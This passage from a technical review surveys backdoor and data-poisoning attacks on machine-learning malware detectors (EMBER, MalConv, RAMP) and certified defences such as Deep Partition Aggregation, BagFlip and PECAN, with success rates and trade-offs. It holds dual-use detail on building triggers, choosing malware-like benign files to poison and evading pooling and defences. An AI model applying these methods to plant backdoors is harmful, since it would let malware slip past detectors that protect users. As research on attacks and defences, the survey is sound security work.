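In the first experiments, the attacker knew the model and the training data, and could set any feature to any value found in a benign file. The table gives the share of triggered malware that the poisoned detector classified as benign, averaged over five runs. It counts only malware that the unpoisoned detector caught before the attacker added the trigger.

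| Poisoning rate | Trees, 8 features, separate values | Trees, 16 features, separate values | Network, 16 features, separate values | Network, 16 features, combined | Network, 128 features, separate values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 69% | 98% | no result | no result | no result |
| 0.5% | 90% | 99% | 79% | 88% | 98% |
| 1% | 97% | over 99.9% | 63% | 89% | 98% |
| 2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 46% | 89% | 97% |

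The tree-based model was much easier to backdoor than the neural network. With a trigger of 16 features, 1,500 poisoned files among 600,000 were enough. The network needed longer triggers, and when the short trigger's values were chosen separately, adding more poisoned files weakened the attack. The attacks barely affected ordinary performance, raising the false positive rate by less than 0.1 percentage points for the tree-based model and by about 0.1 to 0.2 points for the network.

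Another group got a similar result in *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, where a backdoored model trained on EMBER recognised only 3.42% of triggered malware until the researchers filtered its training data. They also found that files made by this attack often evade an unpoisoned classifier, so the table's figures probably include some evasion that the backdoor didn't cause.

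### Triggers that a working program can carry

Changing a value in a table of features is much easier than changing a program so that it has that value and still runs. Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that edits real Windows programs. They excluded the hashed features and then features linked to others (adding a writable section, for example, also raises the total number of sections), which left 17 features. One trigger for the tree-based model set the file size to 1,202,385 bytes, the number of writable sections to 41 and the number of web addresses to 279.

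These limits weakened the attack considerably. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the trees let through 41% to 44% of triggered malware when the attacker chose values separately, and 17% under the combined strategy. The network let through 15% under the combined strategy but 59% when the attacker used the rarest values, which now made it the easier target for that strategy. But raising the poisoning rate to 2% made the limited attack on the trees about as strong as the unlimited attack at 1%.

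Some tests also restricted what the attacker knew. An attacker without access to the detector can train a substitute model and use it to choose the trigger. Limited to the same 17 features, this attacker got about 45% of triggered malware past the trees and 43% past the network. In another test, the attacker had only a fifth of the training data and used a substitute model with the combined strategy. This attack lowered the trees' detection of triggered malware by about 11 percentage points at 1% poisoning and about 40 points at 4%.

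The team also ran edited programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. The tool successfully edited 75 of 100 benign programs, and all 75 still looked benign. Of 100 malicious programs, only 47 carried the trigger for the tree-based model and still behaved maliciously. Most failures happened because the program was already larger than the size the trigger required. These failures matter little when the attacker is preparing poison, since there are plenty of benign programs to choose from, but they matter more later, when a particular piece of malware has to carry the trigger.

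### Networks that read raw bytes

Some detectors read a program's bytes directly instead of using hand-made features. In 2023, D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues attacked two of them, MalConv and AvastNet, in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*. Both are convolutional networks, which slide many small pattern matchers along the file and base their verdict on the responses. The researchers first trained each network on 500,000 programs, including malware from 2015 to 2017, then updated it with about 64,000 more, including malware from 2018. The attacker poisoned the update.

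The simplest trigger was a string of random bytes in a part of the file that Windows doesn't run. In the clean-label version, the attacker added it to benign programs. MalConv hardly learned it. With 30% of the update poisoned and a 2,000-byte trigger, MalConv classified 8.5% of triggered malware as benign, against 4% of the same malware after a clean update. AvastNet learned the trigger somewhat, misclassifying up to 39%, but its results were erratic, with the worst at 5% poisoning rather than 30%.

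The outcome changed when the attacker also controlled the labels. With a 175-byte trigger placed in malware labelled benign, again at 30% poisoning, MalConv classified 91% of triggered malware as benign and AvastNet 90%. Overall accuracy fell by 7.4 and 4.4 points, which an owner would probably notice. When training stopped before detection of ordinary malware got worse, the attack still succeeded on 79% and 82% of triggered malware. Much smaller amounts of mislabelled data can do harm if the files are already good at evading detection. Košťál and Jureček (2026) generated malware that evaded the EMBER classifier in more than 90% of cases, and found that mislabelled files of this kind raised evasion when they made up only 0.5% of the training data.

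D'Onghia and colleagues suggest that MalConv ignored the random bytes because of a step called max pooling. For each pattern matcher, MalConv keeps only the strongest response from anywhere in the file. Random bytes rarely produce the strongest response, so the later layers never receive any sign of the trigger. The group designed a second attack to get through this step. It selects a few pattern matchers at random and sets a target response for each one:

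T_i = max(M_i, G_i) + δ

M_i and G_i are the average responses of matcher i to malware and to benign software, and δ is a small positive number. Because the target is higher than both averages, it will usually survive the pooling. A search program then adds random bytes one at a time, keeping each byte that moves the response closer to the target. Two files can carry the same trigger without sharing any sequence of added bytes.

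An attacker with full knowledge of MalConv needed to poison only about 0.1% of the update for the network to pass all 4,000 malware files carrying the trigger. Attackers with less knowledge were much less successful. One who knew MalConv's design but not its learned parameters or its data had a 32% success rate at 9% poisoning, and one who also had a fifth of the original data reached 38% at 3%. MalConv had resisted a fixed attack that was not based on how the network works, but it failed against an adaptive attack that targeted its pooling step.

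### A report of 420 failed or nearly failed attacks

The broadest claim of natural resistance comes from a single author, Slaymish. *Malware Classifier Backdoor Attacks and Defenses* describes 420 experiments with different poisoning ratios, triggers and types of model. Attack success was mostly below 4%, and tree-based models resisted better than neural networks. The accompanying paper, *Resilient by Design*, is on Zenodo, an archive that doesn't review its deposits.

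A rate below 4% means that the attacks achieved almost nothing, since even an untampered detector misses a few percent of malware. This is credible for weak triggers, and it agrees with what D'Onghia and colleagues found when they gave MalConv random bytes. It does not show that static malware detectors resist backdoors in general, and even many experiments do little to support that claim if none of them includes a strong attack. For tree models, the claim also conflicts with the high success rates found by three separate groups, which are Severi's, Utomo's and the one that ran the data sanitisation study.

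### Which harmless files carry the poison

The choice of features and values explains part of the gap between the results. The attacker's choice of which benign files to poison explains another part, because a model learns little from an example it already classifies correctly.

Training usually changes these models in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to the model's score. That slope is p − y, where p is the probability the model gives that a file is malicious, and y is 1 for malware and 0 for benign software. For a benign file with p = 0.02, the slope is 0.02. For one that looks malicious, with p = 0.9, it is 45 times as large. In a training set of 120,000 files with 1% poisoned, the slopes of the 1,200 poisoned files would add up to 24 in the first case and 1,080 in the second. In the first case, training does almost nothing to make the model learn the trigger, because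 the rest of each file already shows that it is harmless.

Utomo and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on boosted trees at 1% poisoning, using the 2018 EMBER data and the 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024. They limited the trigger to 17 and 19 features, respectively, that earlier work considered safe to edit. When they gave rare values to randomly chosen benign files, the attack success rate was 78% on the older data and 16% on the newer. When they chose the benign files that most resembled malware, it rose to 98% and 99%. Someone who tested only random selection on the newer data could easily have concluded that boosted trees resist backdoors. The group edited only feature values, however, so the rates would probably be lower with real programs, as they were for Severi and colleagues.

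The pooling attack on MalConv followed the same principle. Its standard version used benign programs that the current detector wrongly flagged, on the assumption that the antivirus company would correct the labels before retraining. The attack still reached 100% without that condition, but it needed slightly more poison.

### RAMP: making harmless programs look malicious

An attacker may not find enough benign programs that resemble malware. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that creates them. It adds up to 20,000 bytes to a benign program, in places that do not affect how it runs, to make the detector classify it as malicious. It then writes a trigger of 96 random bytes into the file's DOS header, a mostly unused section left over from MS-DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows. An antivirus service should still label the program benign, since it does nothing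 harmful.

RAMP chooses the added bytes by trial and error. It starts with 20 random candidates for a program, scores each version with the detector, keeps the candidates rated most malicious, and mixes and mutates them to make the next set. Over 50 rounds this takes up to 1,000 queries per program, so poisoning 320 programs would take up to 320,000. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's design, but does need a detector that returns scores and accepts that many queries.

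The search had to start from random bytes. When it started from pieces of real malware, at least five antivirus engines flagged 97% of the resulting programs, which would have given those programs the wrong label for the attack. With random bytes the figure was 1%. Both figures come from samples of 100 programs.

Xin and colleagues tested MalConv and MalConvGCG, a later version that adds a mechanism to control which patterns pass through the network. Both had already been trained on EMBER, and the team updated them with 32,000 programs. The table shows attack success averaged over five runs.

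| Detector | Poisoning rate | Trigger alone | RAMP, bytes in unused space | RAMP, bytes in a new gap before the first section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 1% | 5% | 73% | 65% |
| MalConv | 10% | 31% | 73% | 77% |
| MalConvGCG | 1% | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| MalConvGCG | 10% | 27% | 46% | 38% |

At 1% poisoning, the attack's average success rate on MalConv was 73%, which is a better guide than the rate above 90% that the paper emphasises. The standard deviation was 19 points, so an attacker might do far better or worse on any one attempt. Accuracy on clean files fell by less than half a point.

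MalConv's resistance to random triggers disappeared once the poisoned programs looked malicious. MalConvGCG held up much better in these tests, but it did worse than MalConv against PBA, a trigger that its designers had found by searching for bytes that make malware look benign. At 1% poisoning, even without RAMP, MalConvGCG classified 65% of malware carrying the PBA trigger as benign, compared with 10% for MalConv. Adding RAMP raised MalConvGCG's figure to more than 99%. An owner who picked MalConvGCG for its results against random bytes would therefore have picked the weaker model against PBA.

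Some of the PBA trigger's success may again be evasion, since its designers searched for bytes that fool a detector. The team checked that 1,000 poisoned files of each kind still had a valid structure but did not run them, which leaves some doubt about whether real programs would still work after poisoning.

RAMP also got past three published defences. One of them, Anti-Backdoor Learning, changes the training procedure, so it counts as built in. It relies on models learning poisoned examples unusually fast, so it isolates the examples with the lowest error and then trains the model to forget them. RAMP's poisoned files are hard to learn because they look malicious, and the method isolated none of the 320 in MalConv's training data and only 8 in MalConvGCG's. It also made both detectors much less accurate. MalConv's accuracy dropped from 99% to 56%, and it still let through nearly all triggered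 malware. MalConvGCG caught all triggered malware, but its accuracy was 50%, the same as flagging every file in a balanced dataset. The other two defences, one that checks inputs and one that prunes the network, had little effect.

RAMP adapts to the detector by querying the model it is trying to poison. Xin and colleagues did not adapt it to any of the three defences, so an attacker who knew about the defence could presumably do at least as well as RAMP did.

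### Why trees resist general damage but not triggers

Results on connected devices seem to favour tree-based models. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of four types of intrusion detector, using three datasets of over a million traffic records each. The tree-based models were gradient boosting, the family that includes LightGBM, and a random forest, in which many separately trained trees vote. The others were a neural network and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features.

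The team flipped labels, injected extreme values, added artificial outliers, and altered malicious records to resemble benign ones. Flipping labels did the most damage, cutting accuracy by up to 40%, and it hurt the neural network and logistic regression most. The two tree models were more stable against every kind of poison, but they also lost accuracy when labels were flipped.

The attacks were fixed and applied in the same way to every model, and none planted a backdoor. The paper doesn't state what share of the data the team poisoned, so it can't show how much poisoning a tree model would tolerate. Accuracy is also a weak measure for this kind of data. On one collection, the unpoisoned random forest had an accuracy of 99.3% but an F1 score of 74.2%. The F1 score combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct.

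The way trees split files can explain both this stability and the success of backdoors. A tree divides files by whether a feature is above or below a threshold. Only the order of the values matters, so an extreme value has no more influence than a large one, much as with ANTIDOTE's medians. Logistic regression multiplies each value by a weight, so a single extreme record can shift its boundary a long way.

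But thresholds also make it easy to isolate a small group of files. If thousands of benign training files have exactly 41 writable sections and almost no malware does, a tree can separate them with two splits, one at "more than 40" and one at "more than 41". It can then lower the score of everything in that group without affecting other files, so clean accuracy stays high. Voting in a random forest does not prevent this, because poisoned files can reach every tree.

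### Removing features and limiting weights

A defender who keeps the same type of model can still choose which features it uses. The obvious ones to remove are those that the model relies on and an attacker can edit. In *Securing ML-based Android Malware Detectors*, a project with the Polish research institute NASK, Bartłomiej Marek proposes selecting features to make Android detectors less vulnerable to backdoors. The project summary includes no figures, so it doesn't show how well this works.

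Selecting features without considering attackers can weaken a classifier. Earlier work found that reducing the number of features can make a classifier easier to evade. Each remaining feature tends to carry more weight, so an attacker has to change fewer of them. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) build on this finding with a method that chooses features using assumptions about how an attacker can alter data. They tested it on spam and malware. They studied evasion, not poisoning, but a detector that relies on a few editable features would also be an easy target for a backdoor.

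Poisoning can also affect feature selection. Severi and colleagues cite work by Huang Xiao and others showing that small amounts of poison can distort the results of common automatic methods, including lasso and ridge regression. A defender would therefore do better to choose features using old or vetted data, before adding new files from outside.

Lasso and ridge are also forms of regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training error. Lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, λΣ|w_i|, and ridge the sum of their squares, λΣw_i², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model scores files by adding up weighted features, and a trigger made of k features, each either present or absent, must lower a file's score by s. Under lasso, the penalty for learning the trigger is λs however many features it has. Under ridge, the penalty is smallest when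 each feature has a weight of size s/k, which gives a total of λs²/k. If s is 6, the ridge penalty is 9λ for 4 features, 2.25λ for 16 and 0.28λ for 128.

Ridge therefore discourages short triggers much more than long ones, so it would help most when an attacker can edit only a few features. EmberNN was regularised with dropout instead, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step and so discourages reliance on any one of them. Dropout may partly explain why attacks on EmberNN needed longer triggers than attacks on the trees, but Severi and colleagues did not test it separately.

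The penalty also has to outweigh the reduction in training error from learning the trigger. For a benign file with p = 0.02, the error is −ln(0.98), or about 0.02, so learning the trigger on 1,200 such files reduces the total error by at most about 24. For benign files with p = 0.9, the error is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, and the reduction could reach about 2,760. A moderate penalty might block the first kind of poison, but one strong enough to block the second would also stop the model from learning any real pattern found in only a thousand or so files. The model may need such a pattern to avoid flagging a legitimate installer that resembles malware.

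## Ensembles that guarantee a verdict against a fixed number of poisoned examples

Feature selection, regularisation and a careful choice of model can make a backdoor harder to plant, but none of them guarantees that an attack will fail. Some ensembles offer a certificate, which is a proof that a given verdict cannot change if the attacker poisons at most a stated number of training examples. This guarantee comes from how the designer divides the training data among the models. On malware data, however, the certificates researchers have computed cover only small amounts of poisoned data and come with a large loss of accuracy.

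### One vote per poisoned file

Levine and Feizi (2020) described the basic design in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It works in three steps.

1. A fixed rule assigns every training example to one of k parts. The rule computes a number from the example's own content and takes the remainder after dividing by k. Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values of each image. For programs, a checksum of the file would do.
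2. The same learning algorithm trains one model on each part, using nothing from the other parts.
3. To judge a new input, all k models vote, and the class with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the class with the lower number.

In a random forest, poisoned files can reach every tree, but here each file can influence only one model.

The certificate follows from that. Suppose an attacker inserts one file. The rule sends it to a single part, and the other k − 1 parts contain exactly what they did before, so their models and votes stay the same. At worst, one model switches its vote from the winning class to the other. The winner then loses a vote and the other class gains one, which narrows the gap by two. Deleting a file has the same effect. Altering a file counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part, so it can change two votes. For two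 classes, the number of insertions and deletions that a verdict is certain to survive is

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winning and losing classes, t is 1 if a tie would go to the losing class and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

If 100 models vote 80 to 20 that a file is malicious, 29 files inserted into the training data can at worst shift the vote to 51 to 49, which leaves the verdict unchanged. A thirtieth could produce a tie, which goes to "benign" if that class has the lower class number. The verdict is therefore guaranteed against 29 insertions or 14 alterations, however ties are broken.

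An attacker who poisons 1% of a 600,000-file training set controls 6,000 files. Even a unanimous vote of 100 models guarantees the verdict against at most 49 inserted files. To guarantee it against 6,000, the defender would need more than 12,000 models that all agree, each trained on fewer than 50 files. If the attacker altered existing files instead of adding new ones, the defender would need more than 24,000 models, each trained on fewer than 25 files.

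Using more parts therefore allows larger certificates, but each model learns from less data and makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on three image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

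| Data | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

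On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's best guarantee covered nine changes to a training set of 50,000 images, or 0.018%. They got this result with 50 parts, while 250 parts gave a guarantee against only five changes. Severi and colleagues, in their 2024 study, cite the figure of nine to illustrate how many parts the method needs, but give the number of parts as 250 instead of 50.

The method did far better on the digits because a model can learn something about them from 20 images, and because there are ten classes. Models that are right half the time spread their mistakes over nine wrong digits, so the correct digit still gets the most votes. A malware detector has only two classes, so every mistake is a vote for the same wrong answer, and a model that is right half the time adds nothing to the vote.

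The certificates cover considerably more poisoned examples if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi's variant learns general features from all the images without their labels, then gives each model only the labels for its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the verdicts on half the test images were guaranteed against 392 changed labels, and the vote was 89% accurate. This could suit a defender who trusts the files but worries about a labelling contractor. It would not help against someone who uploads poisoned programs, because the content of those programs would affect the shared features.

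*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by reusing each example in several models in a structured way, so that each model trains on more data. Severi and colleagues call the improvement modest.

### What a certificate covers

The proof makes no assumption about what the poisoned files contain or how the attacker chose them. It holds even if the attacker has read the source code, knows which part each file will go to and sends every file to a different one. No adaptive attack can beat a certificate while staying within its bound, which is a big advantage over defences that researchers can only test, such as the filters that Koh and colleagues defeated.

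The certificate gives no guarantee when the number of poisoned files exceeds the bound. Thirty well-aimed files might reverse an 80 to 20 vote, or they might not change any model's verdict on that input. A defender also needs an upper limit on how many files an attacker could have contributed, which the owner of an open malware feed may not know.

The guarantee depends on training the models completely separately. The network code that Levine and Feizi started from scaled every image with constants computed from the whole training set, so a single poisoned image could have slightly affected every model. They changed it to compute the constants separately for each part of the data. A malware pipeline could easily break the guarantee in the same way, for example by choosing features or rescaling file sizes using the full data. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted each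 part before training and fixed the random seeds.

A certificate can cover a wrong verdict. If an ensemble trained on clean data would label a piece of malware benign, the certificate may guarantee that it still does so after an attacker poisons many training examples. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble both classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of poisoned examples.

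Certified accuracy can overstate or understate an ensemble's resistance to poisoning. It can overstate resistance because an attacker who has several versions of a program can submit the one with the narrowest vote, even if the median margin is wide. It understates resistance to attacks that aim to lower accuracy overall, because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisoned examples for every test input, while a real attacker has to use one set for all of them.

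In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the input as well as the training data. Deep Partition Aggregation guarantees that the poisoned ensemble gives a triggered file the same verdict an unpoisoned ensemble would give it. The certificate therefore doesn't help against a trigger that would also fool an unpoisoned ensemble, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) acknowledges.

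### BagFlip: certificates from random samples

In *BagFlip*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) computed certificates for malware detectors using EMBER and Contagio, a much smaller malware collection with 6,000 training examples and 135 features.

BagFlip builds on bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the data. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning Attacks* had already proved that bagging alone gives certificates. In the EMBER experiments without triggers, each of 1,000 neural networks was trained on 300 files. If an attacker has poisoned 600 of the 600,000 files (0.1%), the chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. A verdict that more than 76% of all possible samples would produce keeps its majority, whatever the poisoned files contain. With samples of this size, bagging alone cannot certify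 anything beyond about 0.23% poisoning (1,380 files), even if every model agrees, because half of the samples then contain a poisoned file, and at 1% poisoning 95% of them do.

BagFlip reduces each feature to two possible values, then adds random noise by flipping each value in the sampled files with a probability such as 5%. To protect against triggers, it adds the same kind of noise to the file under test. Since the noise often changes features anyway, one feature altered by the attacker shifts the odds of any verdict only a little.

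The table gives certified accuracy on EMBER when the attacker can rewrite all the features of the poisoned files but cannot change their labels or add a trigger to the file under test.

| Poisoned files | Share of training set | Bagging | BagFlip, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83% | 79% |
| 300 | 0.05% | 76% | 77% |
| 600 | 0.10% | 73% | 72% |
| 900 | 0.15% | 62% | 62% |
| 1,200 | 0.20% | 0% | 30% |
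| 1,500 | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |

The guarantees cover more poisoned examples than those on CIFAR-10, but the accuracy without poisoning, in the first row, is discouraging. Ordinary detectors classify about 98% of these files correctly, and both methods score at least 15 percentage points lower.

Zhang and colleagues tested BagFlip against backdoor attackers who could alter just one feature, in both the poisoned files and the malware. By comparison, the triggers that Severi and colleagues built into working Windows programs in 2020 used up to 17 features. BagFlip produced useful certificates on Contagio, but on EMBER it could certify against almost no poisoned files.

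BagFlip's certificates are also probabilistic. They are based on 1,000 random samples and hold with 99.9% confidence for a fixed number of predictions. After that the defender has to train new models, which makes BagFlip poorly suited to a scanner that classifies a million files a day.

### PECAN: voting only when a trigger cannot matter

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) combines Deep Partition Aggregation with a separate proof about triggers. Its certificates are deterministic, so the defender can use the same models indefinitely.

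PECAN splits the training data by a fixed rule and trains one neural network on each part. For each file under test, it uses CROWN-IBP to calculate how far each network's output could move if someone changed up to a given number of features. A network votes only if the calculation proves that no such change could alter its answer, and otherwise abstains.

In the worst case, the attacker's trigger turns every abstaining network against the true verdict, and each poisoned file turns one more. If N₁ networks provably vote for the winning class, N₂ provably vote for the other and N₃ abstain, the verdict survives

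r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions, with t for ties as before. Take the earlier vote of 80 to 20, and suppose that 70 of the 80 votes and 15 of the 20 are provable, so that 15 networks abstain. The formula gives (70 − 15 − 15 − 1)/2, which rounds down to 19. Allowing for a trigger has reduced the guarantee from 29 poisoned files to 19.

Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN against the attack that Severi and colleagues published in 2020. Zhang's team altered 0.1% of EMBER's training files (600 files, or 1,200 changes) and used a trigger of at most three features. PECAN consisted of 3,000 networks, each trained on about 200 files. To certify a verdict against 1,200 changes, about 2,700 of the networks had to provably vote for it. The table compares PECAN with other methods. "No verdict" means the method could not certify its answer.

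| Method | Triggered malware passed | Triggered malware caught | Triggered malware, no verdict | Ordinary files judged correctly | Ordinary files, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67% | 33% | – | 98% | – |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 34% | 42% | 24% | 79% | 5% |
| One network with CROWN-IBP | 7% | 29% | 64% | 62% | 32% |
| PECAN | 2% | 29% | 68% | 42% | 56% |
| PECAN, always giving a verdict | 25% | 75% | – | 89% | – |

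PECAN cut the attack success rate from 67% to 2%, but mostly by abstaining. It detected slightly less of the triggered malware than the undefended network did, and it abstained on more than half of ordinary files.

The result for Deep Partition Aggregation shows that a certified verdict can still be wrong. The 34% consists of wrong verdicts that the vote had certified against 1,200 changes to the training data. According to the theorem, the ensemble would have passed those files even if nobody had poisoned its training data. The trigger worked as ordinary evasion against networks that had each learned from only 200 files.

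PECAN's accuracy on ordinary files falls as triggers get longer. With triggers of up to one, two and three features, it classified 73%, 66% and 42% of ordinary files correctly. Longer triggers are also more dangerous without a defence, when the attack succeeded against 16%, 44% and 67% of triggered malware. Even three features is a short trigger for an attacker who can edit 17.

Zhang and colleagues also tried FPA, a method by Hammoudeh and Lowd that trains each model on all the files but only some of the features. A trigger of three features can then affect only the few models that use them. FPA let through 0.7% of triggered malware and classified 76% of ordinary files correctly, a better result than PECAN's. But its certificate assumes that the attacker only edits a few fixed features in existing training files. It does not cover an attacker who uploads a new program to a malware feed,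 because that adds a row to every model's training data.

### The objection from production

Severi and colleagues argued in 2024 that certified defences are unsuitable for security products, because models in production have hard limits on false positives and certified defences make models much less useful. They added that many security applications have too few malicious examples to split into a large number of parts.

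The EMBER results support the complaint about false positives, although the metrics in the BagFlip and PECAN papers do not include the false positive rate. Deep Partition Aggregation certified a wrong verdict for 15.7% of the 200,000 ordinary test files. If these errors split evenly between benign and malicious files, a scanner that sees a million benign files a day would raise about 157,000 false alarms. If every error were instead a missed piece of malware, the scanner would raise no false alarms but would miss 31% of malware. PECAN gave wrong verdicts on only 1.1% of ordinary files, but an even split would still mean about 11 times as many false positives as a limit of 0.1% allows, not counting the files without a verdict.

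Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false positives, but it would also shrink the certificates for "malicious" verdicts. Suppose a vendor flags a file only when at least 95 of 100 models vote "malicious". A unanimous "malicious" verdict would then survive five poisoned files, but a sixth could make the detector pass the malware. Under simple majority voting, the same verdict would survive 49. The higher threshold makes "benign" verdicts harder to overturn, but that doesn't help against an attacker who wants to hide malware.

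The shortage of malicious examples is worst for new or rare malware. If a family has 500 files in the training set and the defender splits the set into 3,000 parts, at least 2,500 of the models train on no files from that family. Unless the family resembles other malware, those models will probably vote that its files are benign. The ensemble will then miss the family even without an attack, and splitting the data into more parts makes this happen to more families.

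Zhang and colleagues accept that PECAN's certificates are small on large data sets, but argue that it can complement other defences because certificates rule out attacks that use little poison, which filters struggle to find. At 0.1% poisoning, four of the five uncertified defences they tried left the attack success rate at 59% or more. To exceed the certificate, an attacker would have to use more poison, which would make the attack easier to detect.

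This division of labour is sensible, but these results don't show that it would work in a product. The remaining uncertified defence, an outlier filter called Isolation Forest, reduced attack success to 29%, with a standard error of about nine points, and judged 94% of ordinary files correctly. When PECAN had to give a verdict on every file, attack success was 25% and it judged 89% of ordinary files correctly, so it was not clearly better than the simple filter. When PECAN can abstain, Zhang and colleagues suggest sending the undecided files to a fallback system or human reviewers, and they warn that attackers might deliberately cause abstentions to make the system unusable. A vendor that had to send reviewers 56% of a million files a day would find the system unusable even without an attack.

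### The most poison any defence could tolerate

Better engineering might reduce these drawbacks, but there may be a limit to how far. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed one in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjecture that if even the best learning method needs at least n clean training examples to judge a particular input reliably, then no defence trained on N possibly poisoned examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones while staying accurate on that input. The conjecture leaves a constant factor in this limit unspecified.

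The reason is clearest in an extreme case, one of several for which Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture. Suppose there are m possible inputs whose labels are unrelated, so a learner can only learn an input's label by seeing that input. It needs roughly m random examples before a given input is likely to appear. In a training set of N examples, that input appears about N/m times. An attacker who relabels those copies removes all the correct information about the input, so no algorithm can learn its correct label from the data. Wang and colleagues also proved the conjecture for classes whose examples scatter evenly around a centre in a bell-shaped pattern, but the general case remained unproven.

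Leaving the constant aside, the tolerable poisoning rate is 1/n, where n is the number of clean examples needed to judge a given program. A detector could withstand 1% poisoning only if about 100 clean examples were enough. If the program belongs to a rare family that supplies one training file in 10,000, and nothing else in the data resembles that family, n would be around 10,000. A training set of 600,000 files could then tolerate only about 60 poisoned ones, the same as the number of files from that family.

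If the conjecture is right, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. When it splits N examples into N/n parts, each just large enough for a model to judge the input reliably, nearly all the models vote correctly and the verdict holds against close to N/(2n) insertions. Progress would have to come from methods that learn more from each example. Wang and colleagues tried this on images by training the models on both the original pictures and altered copies, with the alterations chosen to suit the data. This doubled certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs, without any loss of accuracy. They did not test security data, where the equivalent would be edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged.

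The conjecture may be too pessimistic about some real attackers. It assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both add and remove examples, but a person uploading files to a malware platform can only add them and cannot choose their labels. It also treats each input separately. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it therefore overestimates the effect of attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, since one set of poisoned examples may not be able to affect many inputs at once.

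### Measuring the robustness of a linear classifier

The conjecture gives a rough scale, but a defender would prefer an exact figure for their own training set. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a figure is hard to find even in a simple setting. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and checks whether the total is above a threshold. The attacker can change only training labels and wants one particular input to get a chosen verdict. The paper defines robustness as the smallest number of labels the attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives the input that verdict.

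Gupta and colleagues proved that deciding whether this number is below a given value is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method that solves all cases can grow extremely fast with the size of the data. The proof converts a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. Vertex cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. They create one training example for each point and one for each link. They set the features so that the attacker can get the desired verdict on the target only by changing, for every link, the label of that link or of a point at one of its ends. Changing a link's label is never better than changing a point's, so the smallest attack is the same size as the smallest cover, which is two for a triangle.

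Certificates are still possible. Deep Partition Aggregation builds a model whose votes give a safe lower bound, without finding the exact number. Gupta and colleagues also settle for bounds. To get a lower bound, they split the training set into parts, solve the problem exactly in each and add up the answers. To get an upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the attacker's label, train a classifier and count the original examples it gets wrong, since changing the labels of those examples would be enough to change the verdict.

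On 15 data sets, the average upper bound ranged from 1% to 31% of the training examples, and computing each one took less than two minutes per input. In one set of handwritten digits, changing two labels out of more than a thousand could make a classifier label a particular 0 as a 4. The lower bounds were much weaker. On a set of 80,136 census records, the upper bound averaged 2,542 labels and the lower bound averaged 87, with a lower bound of zero for most inputs.

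Even an attack as large as the upper bound may fail, because the victim's training may produce a different classifier from the one the attacker wants. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels they had identified and retrained, the target got the attacker's verdict 33% of the time on the census data and 17% on the digits. They did not use malware data, and their theorem covers only changed labels. The closest match in security is an insider who relabels files to get one particular program past a simple detector.

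## Filtering training data for malware and botnet detectors

Vendors that cannot accept the accuracy loss of a certified ensemble can keep their usual model and try to remove the poisoned files before training it. The cleaned data can train any type of model, including boosted trees. On spam data, Koh and colleagues defeated such filters by placing the poisoned examples close together. Backdoor poison in malware data gives a filter more evidence to use, because every poisoned file has to carry the trigger, usually in features that are important to the classifier's output.

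### Three filters on EMBER

Severi and colleagues tested three filters against the backdoor attack they published in 2020. They poisoned 6,000 benign files in EMBER, which is 1% of the training set and 2% of its benign half, and limited the triggers to the 17 features that an attacker can change without breaking the program. The filters examined only files labelled benign and only the 32 features most important to the classifier, on the assumption that the attacker would build the trigger from important features.

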